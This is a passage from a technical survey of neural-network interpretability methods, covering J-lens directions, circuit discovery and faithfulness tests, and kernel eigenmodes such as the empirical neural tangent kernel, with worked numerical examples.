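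Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of directions in the dictionary without changing it. They record which directions are active together and fit an Ising model, a model from physics in which pairs of on-off variables make each other more or less likely to be on. In the synthetic test, the groups matched the true manifolds. On language models, the method recovered known manifolds and found possible new ones. But they consider such grouping unreliable because many directions respond to more than one thing, and they recommend it only until better tools exist.

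The J-lens does not use a trained dictionary. Its only source of randomness is the choice of prompts, and its directions are already named. It improves on an older technique, the logit lens, which applies W_U directly to a middle layer as if J were the identity matrix. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two agree in the last few layers, but the J-lens remains readable at earlier layers where the logit lens does not. A third technique, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer.

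The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so any activation vector has many decompositions into J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the choice by defining the *J-space*, the set of all non-negative combinations of at most k J-lens directions, where k is usually no more than 25. They call this number somewhat arbitrary, though it matches how many directions they saw meaningfully active at once. Given an activation vector, a greedy search picks up to k directions that approximate it well, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. The J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its points may need more than k directions.

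Most of their experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model was told to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left everything orthogonal to both directions unchanged. The model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

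They then repeated the test with ordinary concept vectors, which they obtained by asking the model about each concept and subtracting the average over other concepts. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7% of such a vector's variance. When the researchers scaled both parts to equal size, the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and the remaining part in 5%. When they held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed in all layers, the remaining part's success rate fell to zero.

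Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space directions for their effect on the model's words, so these directions should affect its words, as the researchers acknowledge. The effect on reasoning is less trivial. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluent text but struggled with complex reasoning. PCA would be unlikely to find these directions, because the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. The J-lens therefore leaves most of the variance undescribed. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic method has no direction for a concept without a single-token name.

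## Circuits

A direction describes what a network represents at one layer. To describe how the network gets from an input to an output, researchers today usually use circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components, its edges are connections between them, and together they carry out an identifiable part of the computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions an alternative from the 1990s, when researchers sorted the hidden states of recurrent networks into the states of a finite automaton.

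In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLPs. An attention head moves information between tokens. It takes the inner product of a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each token so far, turns these inner products into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' *value* vectors. An MLP is a small network with one hidden layer of neurons that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the residual stream, so the input to any of them is a sum of earlier components' outputs. Researchers often draw one edge for each term of this sum, so a head in layer 2 can have a direct edge to a head in layer 9.

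### Choices that fix a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the workflow for finding circuits that earlier researchers had followed by hand. In one example, GPT-2 Small continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a larger number. To find the circuit for this behaviour, an analyst first has to make five choices.

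| Choice | In this example | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | attention heads and MLPs | layers, neurons or learned directions, with or without a separate node per token |
| Edges | from each component to every later one | none (whole nodes only), or entire paths from input to output |
| Inputs | sentences about the length of an event | other templates or wordings |
| Metric | the probability of numbers above 17 minus that of the others | the change in all the model's predictions |
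| Replacement for removed parts | activations from sentences where the first year ends in 01 | zeros, averages or noise |

The network doesn't settle any of these choices, and each of them can change which components end up in the circuit.

### Patching and pruning

*Activation patching* tests a component by replacing its activation with one from another prompt. The analyst runs the network on a corrupted prompt, here one in which the war began in 1501, and stores the activations. The analyst then runs the original prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the stored value, and measures how much the metric changes. If the component carries the information that the year ended in 17, the network should now give more probability to numbers such as 05. To patch an edge, the analyst changes only what one later component receives from the earlier one.

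Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it removes incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value each edge carries with the corrupted value. After each removal, it compares the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out for the rest of the search. A higher τ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

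In the example above, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the corrupted inputs and in one case changed with the order in which it tested the edges.

Testing thousands of edges one at a time is slow, because every test needs a new run of the network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once from the gradient. If an edge carries e in the original run and e′ in the corrupted one, the effect of patching it on the metric L is roughly

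L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The two runs give e and e′, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every edge. The analyst then ranks the edges by the size of this product and keeps the top k.

The estimate is exact if L is linear in e and can otherwise be badly wrong. Suppose L = ReLU(e), e = 1 and e′ = −3. Patching changes L from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1, but the estimate is −4 × 1 = −4. If the original value is −3 and the corrupted one is 1, the true effect is 1, but the gradient at −3 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. In the first case, ten evenly spaced points starting at −3 include two with a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.8.

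Such errors are common in practice. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The method still matched human-made circuits from earlier work better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough ranking may be enough to find the important edges, although the researchers acknowledge that these circuits are an imperfect standard. They suggest using gradients to discard most edges and ACDC to prune the rest.

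### Learned features as nodes

A head or neuron usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead use the dictionary directions of SAEs as nodes. They write each activation vector in Pythia-70M as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error ε. The SAE's coefficients and ε become nodes. Including ε ensures that the enlarged graph computes exactly what the model computes. The analyst can then patch each node, or estimate the effect of patching it from gradients averaged over ten points.

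Marks and colleagues tested this on the agreement of subjects and verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does" and not "do". They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C by

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score on the task, m(C) is the score with every node outside C fixed at its average, and m(∅) is the score with every node fixed this way. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

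That comparison favours the learned features, because a single error node holds a whole vector while a neuron holds one number. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, but removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so much of the computation passes through nodes that nobody has interpreted. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

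Their features were still useful for correcting a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. After a person removed the features that seemed to be about gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%.

Researchers at Anthropic extended the approach to production models with *attribution graphs* (2025). They replace the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs from MLP inputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values observed on a given prompt. The features then affect one another linearly, so each feature's effect on another is its own activation times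 a fixed weight.

The replacement doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the method adds the difference back as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what produced it. The graph also can't explain why a head attended to a particular token, because the attention weights are frozen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and adds that the weights between features are noisy when considered across all prompts, so researchers have to draw a separate graph for each prompt.

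### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that transcoders describe a substitute network, whose account is hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. Their alternative is *parameter decomposition*, which splits each weight matrix W into simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Given activations h, the part UVᵀ produces (V·h)U. It reads the value along direction V and writes along direction U, so it is a piece of the computation that links two directions. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

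*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a matrix generally has many decompositions, so many different sets of parts can add up to W. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring each input to need as few parts as possible. A second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. An unneeded part has g = 0, and removing any combination of unneeded parts, wholly or partly, must not change the output. If two parts contribute 3 and −3 to the same number, removing both leaves it unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed.

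Three versions of the method appeared in 2025 and 2026. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025) used components as large as the whole network, so it needed a lot of computation. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) introduced the smaller parts and tested the effect of removing random combinations of them. The 2026 version also uses gradient ascent to search for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

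Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use after training and an average of 205 were needed per token. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when they removed random amounts of the unneeded parts, and to about 2.95 when they removed those parts completely. According to the researchers, the original model had that same loss after roughly a tenth of its training, so the increase of about 0.24 is not trivial.

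| Steps in the search for damaging removals | KL divergence from the model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition thus falls well short of the requirement that *any* combination of unneeded parts be removable. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

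The result on dictionary size is more encouraging. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. The difference follows from the removal test. If the method split one mechanism into many overlapping parts and marked only one as needed on each input, switching some of the others back on would distort the output. The number of parts used therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the dictionary size, at least in the models the researchers tried.

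A part can also span several attention heads. One head in the model's second attention layer attends mainly to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found one query part and one key part that produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing others had little effect. A circuit with heads as its nodes would split this mechanism across several nodes.

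Later work in 2026 aims to reduce the computation required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of the data. *Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes activations and weights together, using the example of a circuit that identifies which of two people receives something.

### Training a network to have small circuits

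Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the network instead of the tool. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

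Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and pruned sparse and dense models to the smallest set of nodes that solved each task well enough. A node was a single neuron, attention channel or residual coordinate, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. When the models had the same loss on general text, circuits in the sparse ones were about 16 times smaller than in the dense ones.

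The circuit that closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP writes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as a key, which makes it attend to the opening mark, and the second as a value, which it copies to the end of the string. The model still solved the task with all other nodes fixed at their averages. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged its performance.

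This is the most complete explanation of a circuit among those discussed here, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models. Circuits for harder tasks also contained nodes with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model.

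The sparsity is imposed during training, so these circuits are more clearly part of the sparse network than pruned circuits are of a dense one. To test whether dense networks contain the same circuits, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" coordinate and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They call these results preliminary, and some transfer is expected because they trained the maps to make the two models agree.

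### Whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces what the whole model does on the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much a faithfulness score depends on how the circuit is tested in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They mainly studied the best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The score is the circuit's preference for the right name as a percentage of the full model's preference.

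Wang and colleagues found that their circuit preferred the right name 87% as strongly as the full model does. They replaced nodes outside the circuit with averages and treated each token position separately. However, they had specified the circuit in terms of edges, and when Miller and colleagues removed edges instead of nodes, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model does. Removing components at every token position lowered the scores, as did replacing nodes with activations from other prompts instead of averages.

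A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the real circuit. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, so a good average can hide large errors that cancel. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

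Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement values help to define the task, and they don't conclude that one method is right. In one tiny transformer, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x", an edge carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing its activation with one from another input leaves the positions intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys them and makes the edge look essential. ACDC had performed poorly on this model because Conmy and colleagues searched using activations from other inputs but judged the result against a circuit suited to replacement with zeros. Once Miller and colleagues made the search method and the reference circuit consistent, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

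This is a good answer for the choice of replacement values, because a researcher can decide whether knowing the positions, or knowing that a name should come next, is part of the behaviour to be explained. But it doesn't justify the variation between prompts, since the circuit is supposed to work on all of them. Some disputed choices also don't correspond to different questions about the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

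### Whether it is the only one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of rival circuits. An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we set B to zero, A alone still produces the right output, and vice versa. Each node is therefore a perfect circuit of minimal size. ACDC would delete whichever edge it tested first and keep the other.

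Patching can also miss both nodes. If X = 1 and we overwrite only A with 0, the output stays at 1 because of B. But if X = 0 and we overwrite only A with 1, the output changes. More generally, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), patching corrupted activations into a clean run finds components that are all necessary, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run finds components that are each sufficient.

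In this example, the analyst can identify a single circuit by comparing each candidate with the network under interventions on individual nodes. When X = 1 and the analyst sets A to 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every such intervention. The network itself is therefore redundant, and the analyst's mistake was to look for the smallest circuit.

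In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible subgraph and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in each circuit, in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

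Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The XOR network has only 18 connections, so its 85 circuits must overlap heavily. A circuit also passed if it gave the right answers, even if its intermediate values didn't resemble the network's. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers were also only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

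Evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the same answer in parallel, much like A and B above. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that real models often contain alternative circuits for predictions made with low confidence, and fewer of them for high-confidence predictions. The evidence for a unique circuit may therefore be stronger for some predictions than for others.

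One reply is that uniqueness isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also mention that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict and control the model. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to repair a classifier, but it doesn't help decide which circuit the network contains when rival circuits predict equally well.

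### Whether it holds on other inputs

Researchers find a circuit using a narrow set of prompts, so it may describe those prompts better than it describes the behaviour they want to explain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Marks and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. The early layers of their model mostly handled specific words, so they measured faithfulness on new sentences only from layer 2 onwards.

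The choice of nodes affects the result here too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of heads and MLPs with circuits made of neurons. The head-and-MLP circuits stayed much the same across inputs, but those for unrelated tasks also looked alike because they contained largely the same MLPs. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between inputs to the same task. Stability across inputs is therefore weak evidence unless the circuit also differs from those for other tasks.

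A stronger test is to predict a failure that nobody has observed yet. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold for nested lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists by producing one closing bracket instead of two.

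The circuit therefore implies that the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list would make the model close two brackets, and it did. Both predictions concern inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, so their success is better evidence for the mechanism than a high faithfulness score on the original prompts.

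## Kernels and their eigenmodes

Directions and circuits are parts of a network, located at a layer or among its components, while kernel eigenmodes are patterns over a set of inputs. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similarly the network treats two inputs, and its value does not depend on their order. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) includes the standard condition that a kernel is *positive semi-definite*, meaning its matrix of values on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Every kernel below meets this condition.

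On N inputs, the kernel's values form an N-by-N matrix. An eigenmode ψ is an eigenvector of this matrix, scaled to length 1. It gives each input xᵢ one number ψ(xᵢ), and these numbers satisfy

Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ψ(xⱼ) = λ ψ(xᵢ)

where λ is the eigenvalue. If we divide both sides by λ, the left side makes sense for any input x, including one outside the set:

ψ(x) = (1/λ) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ψ(xᵢ)

The mode's value on a new input x is a weighted sum of its values on the dataset's inputs, with more weight on inputs that are similar to x under the kernel. The kernel, a function of two inputs, and the dataset together give a function of one input. The formula divides by λ, so it fails for modes with an eigenvalue of zero and magnifies any error in the kernel when λ is tiny. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, omits the factor 1/λ, which changes only the scale of the function.

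### Three kernels

| Kernel | Value on x and x′ | Meaning of a large eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation kernel | h(x)·h(x′), where h is a layer's activation vector | the activations vary a lot along this pattern |
| Neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel | the average of z(x)z(x′) over random weights, where z is the output | the outputs of untrained networks vary a lot along this pattern |
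| eNTK | g(x)·g(x′), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights | a small change of weights can alter the outputs a lot along this pattern |

The NNGP kernel's value for two inputs is the average product of the network's outputs on them over random draws of the weights, as in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020). The average output is zero, so this value is also the covariance of the two outputs. In a very wide network, each output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Neal showed this in 1994 for one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended it to deep networks. The kernel therefore determines the distribution of functions that the network might compute before training.

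For one wide layer of ReLU units with standard normal weights and a suitably scaled output, the kernel has a simple formula. If two inputs have length 1 and an angle θ between them, then

K = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

The kernel is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. On four inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the constant mode (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 has eigenvalue 0.82, the alternating mode (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 has eigenvalue 0.18, and the other two modes both have eigenvalue 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the variance, across random networks, of the outputs' component along that mode. Untrained networks of this kind therefore tend to compute nearly constant functions rather than alternating ones.

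*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that one can also make predictions with this kernel by conditioning the normal distribution on the training answers. But the kernel contains no trained weights, so its modes on the same inputs are identical for all networks with the same architecture and initial distribution of weights, even if those networks learn different things.

Greenspan and colleagues propose ranking modes by eigenvalue as a first approximation to relevance. They interpret an eigenvalue of the NNGP kernel as the mode's prior variance, and an eigenvalue of the tangent kernel as the rate at which the network learns the mode. These are different kinds of relevance, and neither measures how much a mode contributes to a trained network's output.

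A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output, so its eNTK has a value for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs. Lin either uses one output at a time or stacks all the values into one large matrix, whose modes give each input one number per output. The full eNTK is the sum of *layerwise* kernels, each using only the gradients with respect to one layer's weights.

### Data modes and directions

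Suppose that four inputs have the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) in a layer of two units, after we subtract the mean. Let H be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. The two-by-two matrix HᵀH is the covariance matrix multiplied by the number of inputs. It has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 16 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The activation kernel is the four-by-four matrix HHᵀ:

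| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| x₂ | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| x₃ | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| x₄ | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 16, 4, 0 and 0. The mode with eigenvalue 16 is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which separates the inputs by the sign of the first unit. The mode with eigenvalue 4 is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which separates them by the sign of the second unit.

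The eigenvalues agree because of the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

H = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The kernel's modes are the vectors uₖ, which have one entry per input, and the vectors vₖ are directions in activation space, with one entry per unit. The singular values sₖ are 4 and 2 here, so the shared eigenvalues are their squares, 16 and 4. To get a mode from its direction, we compute the direction's value on every input and divide by sₖ. The direction (1, 0) has the values 2, 2, −2 and −2, and dividing by 4 gives the mode (1, 1, −1, −1)/2.

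The same rule holds for new inputs. An input with activations (1, 3) has kernel values of 5, −1, 1 and −5 with the four original inputs, so the extension formula gives it the value (5 − 1 − 1 + 5)/2 ÷ 16 = 0.25 on the top mode. The direction (1, 0) has the value 1 on this input, and dividing that by 4 also gives 0.25.

The modes of the activation kernel are therefore principal components, described by their values on inputs. Choosing between them and the corresponding directions is a matter of convenience. The equivalence requires subtracting the mean. If the mean in the example were (10, 5) and we left it in, the top mode would have an eigenvalue of about 514, and its values on all four inputs would have the same sign, because it would mostly reflect the mean.

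Replacing H with the Jacobian J gives the corresponding result for the eNTK, which is JJᵀ. Each data mode is now paired with a direction in *weight* space. A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition points out that every mode can therefore be read as a set of inputs or as a set of weights. For the two-unit network and its inputs A and B, the data mode (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 27, is paired with the weight direction (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1)/√6. A small step of length ε along this direction raises both outputs by about 3.7ε. The data mode (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, is paired with (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1)/√6, and a step of the same length raises the output on A by about 1.2ε and lowers the output on B by the same amount.

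A weight direction identifies the weights that could change a pattern, which may not be the ones that produce it, so these weight directions are not circuits. All six weights have entries of equal size in both directions, but two of the six are zero in the network and contribute nothing to its output. The weight side, JᵀJ, also sums over all the inputs. The blog post suggests that this mixes different circuits together, because a weight may belong to one circuit when the input is a handwritten 3 and to another when it is an 8. It proposes clustering the inputs first and recomputing JᵀJ within each cluster, which should give cleaner groups of weights if the suggestion is right.

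The eNTK overlaps with the activation kernel. In the two-unit network, the eNTK is 15 for an input with itself and 12 for A with B. The two outgoing weights contribute 5 and 4 of these totals, which are the inner products of the hidden activations, and the incoming weights contribute the other 10 and 8. Lin derives the general pattern for transformers. Each layerwise kernel combines the inner product of the activations entering a weight matrix with a factor that compares how sensitive the network's outputs are to what the matrix produces on each of the two inputs. For the final matrix, that factor doesn't depend on the inputs, so the layerwise eNTK for each output is the activation kernel. For earlier matrices, the kernel is large when the two inputs both have similar activations and make the rest of the network respond similarly to changes.

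The Jacobian J is usually too large to store. Lin estimates that it would take up 40,000 gigabytes for a model with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs. But the Lanczos algorithm can find approximate top modes without storing J, because it only needs the products of K with a series of vectors. For each vector q, two passes of automatic differentiation compute Kq as J(Jᵀq). Lin uses 2k of these products to find k modes.

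### When tangent modes govern learning

In the lazy regime, tangent modes have a proven role. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives it in a few steps. Let r be the vector of errors on the training inputs, meaning the outputs minus the targets, and let the loss be half its squared length. A small step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. To first order, it changes the outputs by J times this, or −ηJJᵀr. Since JJᵀ is the eNTK, the errors in continuous time follow

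dr/dt = −Kr

If K stays constant, the modes evolve independently, and the error along a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). With eigenvalues of 27 and 3, as in the two-unit network, the error would fall to 1% of its initial size at t = 0.17 along the faster mode and at t = 1.54 along the slower one.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed that K stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit, under their scaling of the weights. They also pointed out that learning is fastest along the modes with the largest eigenvalues, which gives a theoretical reason for stopping training early. If training stops at time t, the network has learned very little along modes with eigenvalues far below 1/t.

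The modes also determine what the network computes after training. If all outputs start at zero, a lazily trained network ends with the function K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. Writing this in terms of the modes and applying the extension formula gives

f(x) = Σₖ (ψₖ·y) ψₖ(x)

In this regime, the network's output is exactly a sum of tangent modes, each multiplied by its inner product with the targets, so tangent modes are features in a strong sense. The eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each mode, but they don't appear as separate factors in the sum.

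Large width alone doesn't make training lazy. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes laziness to scaling, and shows that almost any model trains lazily if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant and the output starts near zero. Take a model with weights a and c, both initially 1, whose output on a single input is α(ac − 1). The initial output is 0, the target is 1, and the kernel is proportional to a² + c². If α = 1, training has to raise ac to 2, which doubles a² + c² from 2 to 4. If α = 100, training only has to raise ac to 1.01, so the kernel grows by 1%. Some ways of taking the width to infinity are not lazy, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these can outperform the lazy ones.

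### Networks that learn features

The proof poses a problem for interpretability because the tangent modes in the lazy regime are essentially the same before and after training. They depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs, and the targets affect only how much the network uses each mode. When a network does learn features, its kernel changes, and the formula for its output no longer holds with either the initial or the final kernel.

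Bell and Geyer's team derived an exact formula that does cover such networks. The trained network's output equals a starting value plus a sum of terms, one for each training example at each training step. Each term compares the gradient on the training example at the start of the step with the gradient on the new input averaged over the step. For classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, these terms combine into a single kernel. The proof requires the untrained network to give every input the same output, which the team arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

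This shows that a finite network can be a kernel method without being lazy, but its kernel is built from gradients along the whole training path. The eNTK of the finished network uses only the gradients at the end of that path. Computing the exact kernel requires the weights from every step, which developers rarely release.

Using the final eNTK to find features in ordinary networks therefore rests on a conjecture, as Lin says. Earlier researchers asked whether a kernel method using the final eNTK approximates the function a network has learned. Lin asks whether individual modes match features, and tests this on networks trained for modular addition and on a small language model, none of which is lazy.

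The final eNTK still gives the exact first-order response of the outputs to one more small training step. A mode with a large eigenvalue is a pattern that further training could easily alter, but the network might not use that pattern in its current computation, as in the case of the two zero weights. The best theoretical reason to expect a connection between these modes and the current computation is Lin's factorisation, since properties that dominate the activations tend to show up in the eNTK as well. PCA on activations is therefore the natural baseline, and the gradients add something only if tangent modes match known features better than principal components do.

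### Rotating and rescaling

Rotating a layer's activations by R leaves the activation kernel unchanged, because (Rh)·(Rh′) = h·h′. The eNTK also stays the same when the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate for the rotation, because this adjustment rotates the gradients and so preserves their inner products. So if two networks differ only by a rotation of the residual stream, their eigenmodes on the same inputs agree entry by entry, although their directions do not.

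Rescaling a ReLU unit by s changes the modes of the activation kernel, just as it changed the principal components in the French and English example, because it multiplies the variance of the unit's activation by s². *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling units separately can put their variances in any order. In the four-input example, multiplying the second unit by 4 changes the eigenvalues from 16 and 4 to 16 and 64, so the two modes swap places. To rank units, the paper multiplies each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights, so that s cancels.

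The eNTK also changes. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give the rule. If D is the diagonal matrix that rescales the weights, J becomes JD⁻¹ and the kernel becomes JD⁻²Jᵀ. Suppose we multiply the first unit's incoming weights in the two-unit network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

| | A with A | A with B | B with B | Top mode, up to scale |
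| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 15 | 12 | 15 | (1, 1) |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | 406 | 206 | 109 | (1, 0.51) |
| Second unit rescaled by 10 | 109 | 206 | 406 | (0.51, 1) |

All three networks compute the same function, but rescaling a unit makes the top mode almost proportional to that unit's activations, which are 2 and 1 for the first unit and 1 and 2 for the second. In this example, an analyst could make either unit the leading tangent feature without changing the network's outputs.

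Pal and Rai conclude that a quantity that changes in this way is a property of the chosen weights, not of the learned function. They are right, but the quantity is not an artefact of the analyst's tool, because the rescaled networks learn differently. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) write the tangent kernel as a product in which rescaling changes only one factor, which they call the path kernel. By choosing a good rescaling before training, they matched a standard network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset in two thirds as many epochs.

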